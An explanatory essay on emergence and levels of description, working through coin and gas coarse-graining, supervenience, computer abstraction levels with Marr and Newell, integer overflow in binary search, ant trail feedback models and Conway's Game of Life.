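# Emergent properties and levels of description: how wants and tendencies could arise from many simple mechanical parts

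## What are levels of description and emergent properties?

A level of description is a vocabulary for the states and changes of a system, at a chosen degree of detail. An emergent property is, roughly, a property that a whole has and its parts lack. People tend to notice emergent properties when they move from a detailed vocabulary to a coarser one that includes words they had no use for before. A brain consists of cells, an ant colony of ants, and a running program of electrical switching, yet people say that a person wants lunch, a colony is moving to a new nest, and a program is trying to open a file. Philosophers and scientists have long disagreed about whether such statements add anything to the facts about the cells, ants and switches. The dispute goes back to John Stuart Mill, who distinguished effects that simply add up from effects that seem new in kind, such as those of chemical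 combination. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) recounts that G. H. Lewes later coined the term "emergent" for the new kind.

A container of gas is the usual example of one system with two descriptions. The mechanical description gives the position and momentum of every particle, and there may be 10^23 of them. The thermodynamic description consists of a volume, a pressure and a temperature. From those three numbers, an engineer can predict that halving the volume at constant temperature will roughly double the pressure. The engineer doesn't need the mechanical description for this, which nobody could write out anyway.

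The full state of all the parts is the *microstate*. A *macrostate* is a coarser state that many microstates share, and a *coarse-graining* is the many-to-one map that takes each microstate to its macrostate. For temperature the map is simple: average the kinetic energy of the particles. Rizi writes it, in units that set Boltzmann's constant to one, as

T = (1/3) m⟨v²⟩ (1 ± 1/√N),

where m is the mass of a particle, ⟨v²⟩ the mean squared speed and N the number of particles. The last bracket shows where the word "temperature" applies. With 100 particles the fluctuation is 10 per cent. With 10^23 it is about three parts in a trillion. A single particle has a speed and no temperature at all.

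Most coarse-grainings are useless for prediction. One could sort the microstates of the gas by whether the fastest particle is in the left half of the container, but knowing which half it is in now would help very little in predicting which half it will be in next. Temperature and pressure predict their own next values much better. A *closed description* is a higher-level description whose present state predicts its next state as well as the microstate would. For a real gas, closure is only approximate, but in some small systems one can check it exactly.

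### Ten coins in a row

Ten coins lie in a row. At each step, someone picks one at random and turns it over. A microstate lists the side each coin shows, such as HTTHHTHTTT, and there are 2^10 = 1,024 microstates. If we coarse-grain by counting heads, we get 11 macrostates, from 0 to 10 heads. These differ greatly in size. One microstate has ten heads, ten have nine, and 252 have five.

Suppose the row shows h heads. The chosen coin shows heads with probability h/10, and turning it over brings the count down to h − 1. Otherwise, with probability (10 − h)/10, the count goes up to h + 1. The positions of the heads appear nowhere in this calculation. All 210 rows with four heads have the same prospects: down to three with probability 0.4, up to five with probability 0.6. Someone who knows only the count therefore predicts the next count as well as someone who can see every coin, and the description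 is closed. (It is not certain, but the person watching the coins is no more certain about the next count.)

The longest run of heads behaves differently. With three coins, HTT and HTH both have a longest run of 1. Turning over the middle coin of HTH gives HHH, so the longest run jumps to 3 with probability 1/3. HTT cannot reach a run of 3 in one step, because the only possible results are TTT, HHT and HTH. The chance of reaching 3 therefore depends on how the coins are arranged, not just on the current longest run, so this description is not closed.

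Keeping a record of earlier values does not fix this problem. Suppose the row was TTT and the longest run of heads then rose from 0 to 1. The probability that the next step produces a run of 2 is 2/3 if the new head is in the middle and 1/3 if it is at an end, but we can't tell from the record where the head is.

This matters because the formal definition in *Software in the natural world*, by Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), does allow the observer to use the whole past. A macroscopic process has the property they call information closure when its own past carries as much information about its future as the microscopic process's past does. One of their examples is the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks one of n molecules at random and, with probability q, moves it to the other chamber. They show that the number of molecules in one chamber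 is closed in this sense whatever the starting arrangement. With n = 10, q = 1 and "heads" standing for "left chamber", the model is the same as the row of coins.

Closure is sometimes easy to achieve, though, and a closed description may not capture anything that someone would want to know. Whether the number of heads is odd or even is a closed description, and it is perfectly predictable because every step switches it. The state of the leftmost coin is also closed, because that coin turns over with probability 1/10 whatever the other nine are doing. So is the description that lumps all 1,024 microstates into one, which Rosas and colleagues class as trivial.

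### Supervenience, multiple realisability and reduction

Even a poor coarse-graining depends on the parts, in the sense that the higher level cannot differ unless the lower level does. Philosophers call this *supervenience*. For example, two rows of coins cannot differ in their number of heads unless at least one coin differs. The coins can differ without changing the count, though, since HTT and THT both have one head.

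The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* illustrates the idea with a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must match the original in colour and shape, because those properties supervene on the physical make-up of the canvas. But it is still a forgery, because being an El Greco depends on who painted it, which is a fact about the painting's history. A claim of supervenience is therefore incomplete until it specifies which lower-level facts are in the base.

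Supervenience is also a weaker claim than it sounds. The count of heads and the longest run of heads both supervene on the coins, but only the count is closed. So we can't conclude that a higher-level vocabulary will be useful for prediction just because the parts settle what it describes. Supervenience also doesn't explain why the higher level depends on the parts. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience*, philosophers have worried since the 1980s that it may only indicate that one thing determines another, without being the determining relation.

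*Multiple realisability* means that different kinds of parts, or different arrangements of them, can make up the same higher-level state. Ten coins can show five heads in 252 different arrangements, and ten molecules in two chambers go through the same 11 states as the coins, with the same probabilities. The standard example in the philosophy of mind is pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the thesis that physical states with nothing relevant in common could all realise the same pain. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*, memory is probably multiply realisable but water is not. Critics have replied that if all cases of memory are alike, they may share some physical property.

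*Reduction* is deriving or explaining higher-level facts and laws from lower-level ones. The coin example allows a complete reduction in a few lines, because the rule for the count follows from the rule for picking and turning coins. Ernest Nagel gave the classic philosophical account of reduction as derivation. But usage varies, even about which theory reduces to which. The physicist McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, describes theory reduction as a more general theory turning into a less general one in some mathematical limit, as special relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics at low speeds. A philosopher would normally say that Newtonian mechanics reduces to special relativity.

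### Four things people call a level

In the examples so far, "level" has meant degree of detail. Scientists and philosophers also use the word for several other orderings, and arguments go wrong when a speaker switches between them. In *Levels*, the philosopher of science Craver (2015) suggests asking three questions about any use of the word: what items it sorts, what puts one item above another, and what, if anything, puts two items on the same level. The table shows what puts one item above another in the senses that cause the most trouble.

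| Sense | Items | What makes one higher | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Objects | It is larger | A whale above a louse |
| Composition | Wholes and parts | It contains the other as a part | A sand pile above a grain |
| Mechanism | Activities of a whole and of its working parts | The other contributes to it | Learning a maze above changes in synapses |
| Detail | Descriptions of one system | It omits distinctions that the other draws | "Four heads" above the full list of coins |

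Size is the least mysterious way to distinguish levels. A five-millimetre louse can fasten itself to a thirteen-metre whale, and nobody is puzzled that things of such different sizes can affect each other. Composition is a stricter criterion because things at the lower level must be parts of things at the higher level, and a louse is not part of a whale.

Levels of mechanism are even stricter, because a part must contribute to what the whole does. Craver's example is a rat learning its way through a maze. One component is the hippocampus, a brain region that researchers think forms a map of the surroundings. Within the hippocampus, connections between cells grow stronger, and particular receptor molecules in those connections contribute to the strengthening. A cell in the same region that contributes nothing to learning the maze is not part of this hierarchy.

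Levels of mechanism are therefore local. Craver holds that it makes no sense to ask whether the hippocampus is higher or lower than a working part of the kidney, since neither is a component in the other's activity. This departs from Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam's influential 1958 picture of six layers, from elementary particles to societies, each with its own science. Neuroscience is hard to fit into a single layer because it studies everything from ions to the behaviour of whole animals.

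When two descriptions differ only in detail, they describe the same thing, so there is no cause and effect between what they describe. Craver illustrates this with a cookbook's mistaken claim that a microwave oven sets molecules moving and that their rubbing then heats the soup by friction. The motion of the molecules *constitutes* the soup's temperature rather than producing it. Similarly, a particular row of coins does not cause there to be four heads. Craver calls such relations levels of realisation, and he includes among them the three levels at which David Marr proposed to analyse computing systems.

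A sentence such as "wanting is at a higher level than the firing of neurons" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that the neurons are components in a mechanism, or that "wants" belongs to a coarser description of the same person. Both claims may be true, but they need different evidence.

### Emergent properties, weak and strong

Emergence has no agreed definition, as McKenzie acknowledges. McKenzie uses the simplest one, in which an emergent property of a system is one that its individual parts do not have. For example, a lump of gold is shiny, but a gold atom is not. Diamond and graphite both consist of carbon atoms, but diamond is hard and transparent, while graphite is soft and black. McKenzie excludes mass, volume and charge because the value for the whole is just the sum of the values for the parts.

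In the notebook *Emergent Properties*, Shalizi thinks that a loose definition of this kind is too easy to satisfy. He points out that sane reductionists spend much of their time on how parts interact. If the definition compares the whole only with the parts' own properties, and not with the relations between them, then even pressure and volume count as emergent, and no reductionist has reason to object.

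A sharper test, which Craver takes from William Wimsatt, is to rearrange the parts and see which properties stay the same. If someone remoulded the cells of a hippocampus into a bust of the Dalai Lama, the cells would have the same mass but could no longer process information. Mass is therefore an aggregate property, while the capacity to process information depends on how the cells are organised. Craver insists that this kind of organisation is common. For example, two toothpicks can act as a lever when one is laid across the other, which neither can do alone.

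Shuffling the row of coins does not change the number of heads, so by Wimsatt's test the count is a mere aggregate. The longest run does change with the arrangement, which makes it the better candidate for an emergent property. Yet the count is the closed description and the longest run is not. McKenzie remarks that he does not see how the closure of Rosas and colleagues relates to novelty, and the coins suggest that neither guarantees the other. The conflict is partly verbal, since Rosas and colleagues reserve "emergent" for macroscopic levels that are self-contained, and the count meets that standard. Temperature is also hard to classify. Rizi calls it emergent because no single particle has a temperature, but the particles could exchange velocities without changing the average, just as the coins can be shuffled without changing the count.

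A further distinction matters more for the philosophical dispute. A property is *weakly emergent* if it follows from the parts and their interactions but is hard to derive from them. For example, experimenters in McKenzie's field discovered most new states of matter, including several families of superconductors, before anyone had predicted them, although theorists knew the laws that electrons and nuclei obey. How hard a derivation is depends partly on who attempts it and with what computer. Craver therefore treats the difficulty as a fact about human limits rather than about the mechanism.

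A property is *strongly emergent* if it does not follow, even in principle, from the parts and the laws governing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes C. D. Broad, who wrote in 1925 of properties that nobody could deduce "even in theory" from complete knowledge of the components in isolation or in other wholes. Craver calls this "spooky" emergence and suspects that the idea may be incoherent. A long failure to derive a property does not by itself show that it is strongly emergent, since long failures are also expected if it is weakly emergent.

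Reductionists claim that the parts, their arrangement and the laws governing them determine everything about the whole, so someone with enough knowledge and computing power could derive or explain the whole from these. We may need higher-level words in practice, but on this view they refer to nothing beyond the organised parts.

Emergentists claim that some wholes have properties or follow laws of their own, which a list of facts about the parts would miss. Those who defend only weak emergence accept that the parts determine the higher-level patterns, but think the patterns are real and worth studying in their own terms. Defenders of strong emergence deny that the parts determine everything.

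## How do the levels of a computer fit together?

Computers are a convenient case because people designed every level of them, and engineers have written down how the vocabulary of each level maps onto the one below. Few people suspect strong emergence in an ordinary payroll program, yet programmers use half a dozen vocabularies to describe the same machine. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described these levels in a chapter of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his book on how minds could arise from mindless symbols, and most of them are still in use.

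### From voltages to applications

The lowest level of description most programmers need is *bits*, each either 0 or 1. Voltage varies continuously, so designers choose one range to count as 0 and another to count as 1. They have to design the circuits carefully to make this coarse-graining closed. In the 5-volt logic chips common in the 1970s, an input below 0.8 volts counted as 0 and an input above 2 volts as 1, but makers guaranteed outputs below 0.4 volts for 0 and above 2.4 volts for 1. A slightly poor signal therefore came out cleaner than it went in, and an engineer could predict the next bits from the present bits alone.

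In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) pointed out that one cannot take an arbitrary electronic circuit and describe it as a system of bits. Most circuits have no such description. He concluded that the levels of a computer are more than points of view, because someone has to find a physical system that fits each one.

The memory groups bits into *words*, each with a numbered address. In an imaginary machine with 16-bit words, one word might be 0010000001100101. As a binary number, this is 8,293. As two characters in the common ASCII code, it is a space followed by the letter "e". If the first four bits name an operation and the other twelve give an address, it could also be an instruction to add the number at address 101. The bits are the same in all three readings, and Hofstadter says the right one depends on the role the word plays in the program that uses it.

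A *machine-language* program is a series of words that the processor treats as instructions. If the numbers A, B and Z are at addresses 100, 101 and 102, computing (A + B)/Z takes three instructions on the imaginary machine.

| Assembly language | Machine language | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| LOAD A | 0001000001100100 | Copy the number at address 100 into the processor |
| ADD B | 0010000001100101 | Add the number at address 101 |
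| DIV Z | 0011000001100110 | Divide by the number at address 102 |

Someone writing the middle column can ignore voltages but has to remember where B is stored. An *assembler* is a program that translates each line of the left column into one word of the middle column. Its user can ignore bit patterns and numerical addresses but still has to know the processor's list of operations.

A *compiler* removes that burden too. The programmer writes (A + B)/Z, and the compiler translates the expression into all three instructions. With a different compiler, the same text will run on a processor that has quite different instructions. An *interpreter* does the job another way: it reads one statement of the program, carries it out at once and goes on to the next, without ever producing a machine-language version of the whole. (Many current languages mix the two methods.)

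Compilers are programs too, so somebody has to write them in some language. Hofstadter describes bootstrapping, in which people first write a compiler for a small core of a language and then use that core to write a compiler for the rest. He compares this to the way a child who knows enough words can learn more by talking.

The *operating system* translates requests rather than whole programs. When a program requests a file by name, the operating system turns the name into locations on a disk. It also controls which program uses the processor next, so each programmer can write as if nobody else were using the machine. Applications such as word processors run on top of the operating system. Someone typing a letter doesn't need to think about programming, but pressing "save" sets off work at every level below.

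### Three reports of one failure

Suppose Z is 0 when the processor reaches the division, so the program halts. Hofstadter gives three ways to report such an event. In machine language, execution stopped at location 1110010101110111. In assembly language, it stopped at a DIV instruction. In the compiler language, it stopped during the evaluation of (A + B)/Z.

All three reports are true. The program's author can see from the compiler-language report that Z needs checking, while a technician who suspects a faulty memory chip would rather have the location. The compiler-language report also takes extra work to produce. The machine code doesn't contain the names A, B and Z, so the compiler has to save a table that links locations to lines of the original text. Hofstadter counts high-level error messages among the hardest problems for compiler writers.

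He also asks which program is "really" running when a computer runs a compiled program. The original text and its machine-language translation are both running, because they describe the same events in different detail, just as "four heads" and "HTTHHTHTTT" can both describe the same row of coins. The compiler is not running, since it finished its work beforehand.

Interpreters make it harder to say which program is running, because the processor executes only the interpreter's instructions and the user's program sits in memory as data. It seems reasonable to say that both are running, since anyone who wants to predict the output has to know the user's program too. If the user changes A + B to A − B, the output changes, although the interpreter stays the same. This doesn't mean that a computer runs whatever program someone ascribes to it. A payroll computer is not playing chess, even if philosophers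 disagree about what exactly makes a physical system implement one program rather than another.

### What a higher-level language adds

A higher-level language doesn't let a computer do anything it couldn't do with machine language. If a compiler can translate every program in the language into machine language, then a sufficiently patient person could have written each of the resulting programs directly.

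In practice people aren't that patient. Hofstadter pictures a space of all possible programs, so large that nobody has a sense of what is in it. Each programming language makes some regions easy to reach, and programmers tend to end up there, though the language doesn't force them to.

Newell uses a chessboard puzzle to show how much a change of description can simplify a problem. Suppose we remove two opposite corner squares from a chessboard and try to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. There seem to be far too many ways of laying the dominoes to check them all. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible. Counting colours adds no new fact about the board, but it replaces the search with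 a short proof.

The saying that computers can only do what you tell them goes back, according to Hofstadter, to Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine. It is right in the sense that every step follows from the program and its input, unless the hardware fails. If a programmer writes A − B but means A + B, the computer will calculate A − B.

The saying is wrong if it means that computers cannot surprise the people who program them. Someone who writes a program to compute a million digits of π does not know which digits it will produce. In one of Hofstadter's anecdotes, an operating system slows down at about 35 users, though nobody told it to. Hofstadter adds that the higher-level the language, the less precisely programmers know what they have told the machine to do. Someone who asks a database for a list of customers in alphabetical order, for example, has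 probably never thought about which sorting method the software will use.

### Marr's levels: what, how and in what

In *Vision* (1982), a book on how brains and machines see, Marr used a supermarket cash register to explain a different way to divide our understanding of a computing device.

His top level is the *computational theory*: what the device computes, and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. A cash register adds. To explain why it doesn't multiply, Marr lists four things that shoppers expect:

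1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as the something.
2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
3. Dividing the goods into two piles and paying for each separately makes no difference either.
4. Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Multiplication fails because a purchase of zero would make the whole bill zero. Marr says it is a theorem that the four conditions define addition.

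His middle level is *representation and algorithm*. The same number can be written as 37, 100101 or XXXVII, and the choice affects what is easy to do with it. Powers of ten are easy to spot in ordinary numerals and powers of two in binary, while multiplying in Roman numerals is hard. With ordinary numerals, the register can add from the right and carry, as children learn to do in school.

The bottom level is the *hardware*. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors. Marr also mentions a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to run a standard unbeatable algorithm for noughts and crosses.

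Sorting programs show why it helps to keep the algorithm separate from the computation. Two programs that put 1,000 names in alphabetical order compute the same thing, but they may use different algorithms and take different amounts of time. Insertion sort takes each name in turn and slots it into place among those already sorted, which takes about 250,000 comparisons on a shuffled list. Merge sort sorts the two halves of the list separately and then merges them, with fewer than 9,000 comparisons. If the list is already almost in order, insertion sort may be faster. Marr relied on the same kind of evidence to study the brain. Different algorithms fail in different ways under strain, so experiments on the limits of human sight can help to show which one people use.

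Marr thought the three levels were only loosely connected, and that researchers often looked for an explanation at the wrong one. The afterimage that follows a glance at a light bulb has to do with the physical mechanism of the eye. But a physical mechanism can't fully explain the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Some network in the brain presumably has two stable states, but a full explanation must also include the fact that the drawing has two plausible readings as a solid object. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Researchers later pursued this worry by applying the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor.

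The number of levels is not fixed at three. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, a 1976 working paper by Marr, had listed four, with an extra level between algorithm and hardware at which the algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms. What counts as hardware also depends on which part of the system one is describing. For someone who writes a sorting program in a compiler language, the "machine" is whatever the language manual describes, and a compiler and a processor implement that machine. It is probably best to treat Marr's levels as questions that one can ask again at each step from the processor to the application.

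### Newell's knowledge level

Newell proposed adding another level at the top, the *knowledge level*, which describes a system as an agent with a body, goals and knowledge. This level has one law of behaviour, the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle.

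We could describe the cash register this way, saying that it knows the prices and has the goal of a correct total, so it will display 7 for items costing 3 and 4. But it is simpler to say that it adds. This kind of description is more useful for people. In Newell's example, someone knows where the restaurant is and has said she will be there, so we can expect her to turn up without a theory of her brain.

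The knowledge level has almost no internal structure, unlike the other levels of a computer, where behaviour depends on how the parts are connected. Nothing in the machine corresponds to the knowledge in the way that a voltage corresponds to a bit. Newell's reason is that nobody can list in advance everything a good chess player might notice about a position, such as whether the queen could take a pawn if the bishop moved. The player has a finite set of symbols and procedures that can produce such facts when they matter.

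Newell calls the knowledge level "radically incomplete" because it often gives no prediction. His example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful rival whom he will have to marry. Even a complete account of what the princess knows and wants does not settle which door she will choose.

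The knowledge level also gives wrong predictions. On Newell's account, anyone who knows the axioms of a theory should know everything that follows from them, but nobody does. Newell replies that the knowledge level is an approximation. It works well for predicting that people can find their own bedrooms, but does poorly at predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. He admits that this sounds like an all-purpose excuse, but argues that the symbol level below, the level of programs and data structures, explains where the approximation fails. That is a fair reply only where someone has a symbol-level account, and in 1980 such accounts existed for some computer programs but hardly at all for people.

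### When the sum comes out negative

Addition can fail in the same way. Suppose a cash register keeps its total in cents, as a signed 32-bit number. The total is 2,147,483,647 cents, or about $21.5 million, and the cashier adds a one-cent item. If the arithmetic wraps around, the new total is −2,147,483,648 cents.

The bits explain this, though no fact about addition does. In this way of writing numbers, the leftmost bit counts for −2³¹ and the others for positive powers of two. The largest possible number is a 0 followed by 31 ones. When the register adds 1, the carry runs all the way to the left and leaves a 1 followed by 31 zeros, which stands for −2³¹. Newell remarks that errors at lower levels spread upwards and cause behaviour that the higher level cannot explain. Here such behaviour occurs without an error, because the circuit works as its designers intended and "addition" only approximately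 describes what it does.

The register still obeys all four of Marr's rules. Buying nothing leaves the total unchanged, the order of the items and their division into piles don't affect it, and a refund on the one-cent item restores the old total. This is a problem for Marr because the rules were meant to define addition, but arithmetic that goes round in a circle, like the hours on a clock, satisfies them too. A fifth rule could require that an item with a positive price always raise the total. But no register with a fixed number of digits can obey that rule for every purchase, so the best it can do is stop and report an error.

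Even careful programmers have overlooked wraparound. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described his shock at learning of a fault in a binary search program that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle and discarding the half that cannot contain it. To find the middle, the program adds the lowest and highest remaining positions and divides by two. With positions 1,500,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, the sum wraps around to −794,967,296, and the program calculates the middle as position −397,483,648. The fault can appear only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which helps explain why Bentley did not find it by testing. His proof did not rule it out because the proof was about whole numbers, which have no upper limit, while the machine stores numbers in 32-bit words. Bloch warned that merge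 sort has the same problem.

Programmers disagreed about which level was at fault. Factor Language Blog's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006) blames languages, such as C and Java, that use the machine's own arithmetic. A reader who commented on Microsoft's *Does your binary search work?* (2006) argued that his own program worked because he had documented its limit.

*A survey of binary search* lists the repairs Bloch suggested. One, for Java, lets the sum wrap around but halves it with an operation that treats the leftmost bit as an ordinary positive digit, so the same 32 bits now stand for 3,500,000,000. Another replaces (low + high)/2 with low + (high − low)/2, which never produces a number larger than the highest position. The two formulas are equal in ordinary arithmetic, so a programmer who thinks only about whole numbers has no reason to prefer either.

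## How do simple parts produce order that none of them has?

Engineers designed every level of a computer, but nobody designed the higher levels of a gas or an ant colony, so any order in them has to come from the parts and the ways they affect each other. Sometimes the parts' irregularities cancel out, sometimes those irregularities grow, and sometimes the parts settle into patterns that outlast the parts themselves.

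### Averaging

Ten thousand coin tosses give about 5,000 heads, and the count typically misses that number by about 50, or 1 per cent. A single toss has no such steadiness, because it gives either one head or none.

To see where the 1 per cent comes from, suppose two parts deviate from their averages by a and b. The square of their combined deviation is a² + b² + 2ab. If the parts are independent, the 2ab term averages out to zero over many trials, so the average squared deviations add. With N similar parts, the typical squared deviation is N times that of one part, and the typical deviation is √N times. The total is N times as large, so the fluctuation relative to the total shrinks as 1/√N, the same factor as in the formula for temperature. For 10²² molecules, the relative fluctuation is one part in a hundred billion.

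Averaging works only if the parts are nearly independent. Suppose each pair of coins has a slight tendency to land the same way, with a correlation of just 0.01. Ten thousand coins form about 50 million pairs, so these small effects add up to a typical miss of about 500 heads instead of 50. However many coins we add, the typical miss never falls below 10 per cent of the expected number of heads. Molecules in a gas collide all the time, but distant molecules are almost independent of each other, so averaging still works. Ants that follow each other's trails are not independent enough for it to work in the same way.

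### Amplification

In the same chapter of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that describes the levels of a computer, Hofstadter contrasts the gas with a pinball machine. The exact angle at which the ball hits one post determines which post it hits next, so a tiny difference in that angle can change where the ball ends up.

For example, suppose each bounce makes the gap between two possible paths ten times as wide. Two balls that start a thousandth of a millimetre apart will be a millimetre apart after three bounces and ten centimetres apart after five. To predict one more bounce, we need to know the starting position to one more decimal place. A coarse description such as "the ball is on the left" soon becomes useless. (If we release a thousand balls, averaging returns, and we can predict fairly well what share of them will end up in each lane.)

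Hofstadter points out that a computer combines both kinds of system. The current through a wire follows a simple law, as the gas does, because the random motions of a vast number of electrons cancel out. But the printer's output depends on individual bits, and changing one can change the whole page. On the imaginary machine from the last section, the instruction to add B was 0010000001100101. If the fourth bit changes from 0 to 1, the instruction becomes "divide by B". With A = 12, B = 4 and Z = 2, the program then gives 1.5 instead of 8.

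A computer needs averaging inside each wire to make its bits reliable, but it must not average over the bits themselves. If its output depended only on how many 1s were in memory, two programs with the same number of 1s would do the same thing.

### Ants at a fork

Argentine ants leave a trail of a chemical called a pheromone as they walk, and they tend to follow other ants' trails. In *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the Argentine ant* (1990), Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues tested how this affects a colony's choices. They gave a colony a bridge that split into two equal branches and then rejoined.

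If a thousand ants chose independently, averaging would put about 500 on each branch, give or take 16. The ants did use both branches about equally at first, but the colony then settled on one of them. Deneubourg and colleagues described the choice with the rule

P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / [(k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ],

where P(A) is the probability that the next ant takes branch A, and A and B are the numbers of ants that have already taken each branch. The constant k is the attraction of a branch that no ant has marked. A larger k means that it takes more traffic to sway the next ant. The exponent n is how strongly ants respond to a difference between the branches.

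With k = 20, n = 2, A = 30 and B = 10, the probability is 50²/(50² + 30²) = 2,500/3,400, or about 0.74. The table shows what happens if branch A keeps three-quarters of the traffic while the number of ants grows.

| Ants so far on A and B | P(A) if n = 1 | P(A) if n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 30 and 10 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 300 and 100 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

After four ants, the trail hardly matters. After 40, A's share of the traffic stays about the same if n = 2. After 400, the next ant is more likely to choose A than the earlier ants were, which raises A's share and makes the following ant even more likely to choose A. This *positive feedback* eventually puts nearly all the ants on one branch.

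With n = 1 there is also feedback, but it is too weak to widen A's lead on average. The probability that the next ant chooses A never exceeds the three-quarters share that A already has. If the n = 1 model starts with no ants on either branch, A's long-run share will be between 42 and 58 per cent in about two-thirds of trials, so a colony that follows this rule usually ends up using both branches.

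The branches were alike, so chance in the first few dozen choices decided which one the colony would settle on. Physicists call this kind of outcome symmetry breaking, which is central to Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different" (1972). Once the trail is strong, though, a few stray ants make little difference.

In the model, A and B together are a closed description, since it doesn't matter which ants crossed or in what order. The lead alone is not, because a lead of 20 gives a probability of 0.74 when the counts are 30 and 10, but 0.53 when they are 310 and 290.

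The rule greatly simplifies what ants do. It uses counts to stand in for the strength of the scent that ants respond to, and it ignores evaporation. Researchers choose the exponent to fit the data, and the best value differs between experimental set-ups. So the experiment supports the claim that feedback of roughly this strength can produce a collective choice, but it doesn't show that ants compute anything like the formula.

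Feedback doesn't always lead to a single trail. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* describes ants choosing between two branches that lead to different food sources. When few ants leave the nest, they choose a branch at random. As the flow increases, a trail forms to one source, and when the sources become crowded, there are two trails.

### How many ants does a trail need?

A trail lasts only if enough ants renew it before the pheromone evaporates. Beekman, Sumpter and Ratnieks (2001), in *Phase transition between disordered and ordered foraging in Pharaoh's ants*, found that small colonies forage in a disorganised way, while larger ones use trails.

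Their model has one equation, which Myers (2006), in *Phase Transitions in Insect Populations*, sets out:

dx/dt = (α + βx)(n − x) − sx/(s + x).

Here x is the number of ants at the feeder and n is now the size of the colony. Each of the other n − x ants may find the food by chance, at rate α, or by following the trail, at rate βx, which increases as more ants use it. Each ant on the trail loses it at rate s/(s + x), which falls as the trail gets stronger. (Myers prints a minus sign before βx, but the equation he derives from it requires a plus.)

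The table illustrates how this produces a threshold, using the made-up values α = 0, β = 0.001 and s = 10, with time in minutes. It compares how many ants join the trail per minute with how many lose it.

| Colony size | 5 ants at the feeder | 20 ants at the feeder | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 join, 3.3 lose it | 1.6 join, 6.7 lose it | The trail dies out from either start |
| 500 | 2.5 join, 3.3 lose it | 9.6 join, 6.7 lose it | The trail dies out from 5 and grows from 20 |
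| 1,500 | 7.5 join, 3.3 lose it | 29.6 join, 6.7 lose it | The trail grows from either start |

The ants follow the same rules in all three rows. The middle colony ends up with a trail if it starts with more than about ten ants at the feeder, and without one otherwise. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*. To predict whether there will be a trail, we need to know both the size of the colony and whether there is a trail already.

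Beekman and colleagues tested the model by putting a sugar feeder 50 centimetres from the nest and counting the ants that came. According to Myers, the number of ants at the feeder did not increase in colonies of fewer than 600. In colonies of more than 600, the number rose with colony size, although some trials with larger colonies still produced no trail.

The researchers then compared colonies of 300 and 700 ants, and gave some colonies a head start by placing the feeder next to the nest until 20 to 40 ants were feeding, then moving it to the usual distance. The head start made no significant difference to the colonies of 300. In the colonies of 700, the number of ants at the feeder rose by 4.6 ± 3.3 with the head start and by 2.6 ± 3.3 without it.

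This is the pattern the model predicts, but the evidence for hysteresis looks weaker than that for a threshold. The two averages differ by 2 ants, which is less than the ±3.3 reported for each. Myers suggests another reason why medium-sized colonies gave such varied results in the first experiment: some nests may by chance have contained a larger share of foragers. The threshold of 600 is not universal, because in the model it depends on how easily ants find the food and how easily they lose the trail.

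In some animals, order depends on density, much as it depends on colony size in Pharaoh's ants. Myers describes an experiment in which Buhl and colleagues watched desert locusts march around a ring-shaped arena. In the model behind it, each locust adjusts its direction towards the average of its neighbours, with some random error. The order that can result is a shared direction, which a single locust can't have. When there were few locusts, they never kept a common direction for long. At medium density they marched together but occasionally all turned round, and at high density they kept going the same way for longer than the trials lasted.

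Myers concludes that we can predict such collective behaviour without modelling the complexity of the individual animal. That seems right for these questions. We can leave out how an ant detects pheromone, but not the fact that it does, and other questions about the colony may depend on details that this model omits. (Hofstadter's fictional ant colony that holds conversations goes far beyond anything in these experiments.)

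### The Game of Life

The order in the ant and locust models is statistical and depends on both chance and feedback. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, involves no chance. It is what McKenzie would call a toy model, with so few ingredients that it may reveal the minimum that an emergent property requires.

The game consists of a grid of square cells, each of which is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. All the cells change at once, according to two rules:

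- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are live. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are live. Otherwise it stays dead.

The simplest lasting pattern is a block of four live cells in a square. Each has three live neighbours, so it survives. No dead cell beside the block has more than two, so none comes alive and the block never changes.

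A *glider* has five live cells. Here are its first four generations, with O for a live cell:

```
start     1        2        3        4
.O..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..O.     O.O.     ..O.     .O..     ..O.
OOO.     .OO.     O.O.     ..OO     ...O
....     .O..     .OO.     .OO.     .OOO
```

In the starting pattern, the top live cell has only one live neighbour, so it dies. The dead cell at the left of the second row has three, so it comes alive. After four generations the original shape is back, one cell further down and one further to the right.

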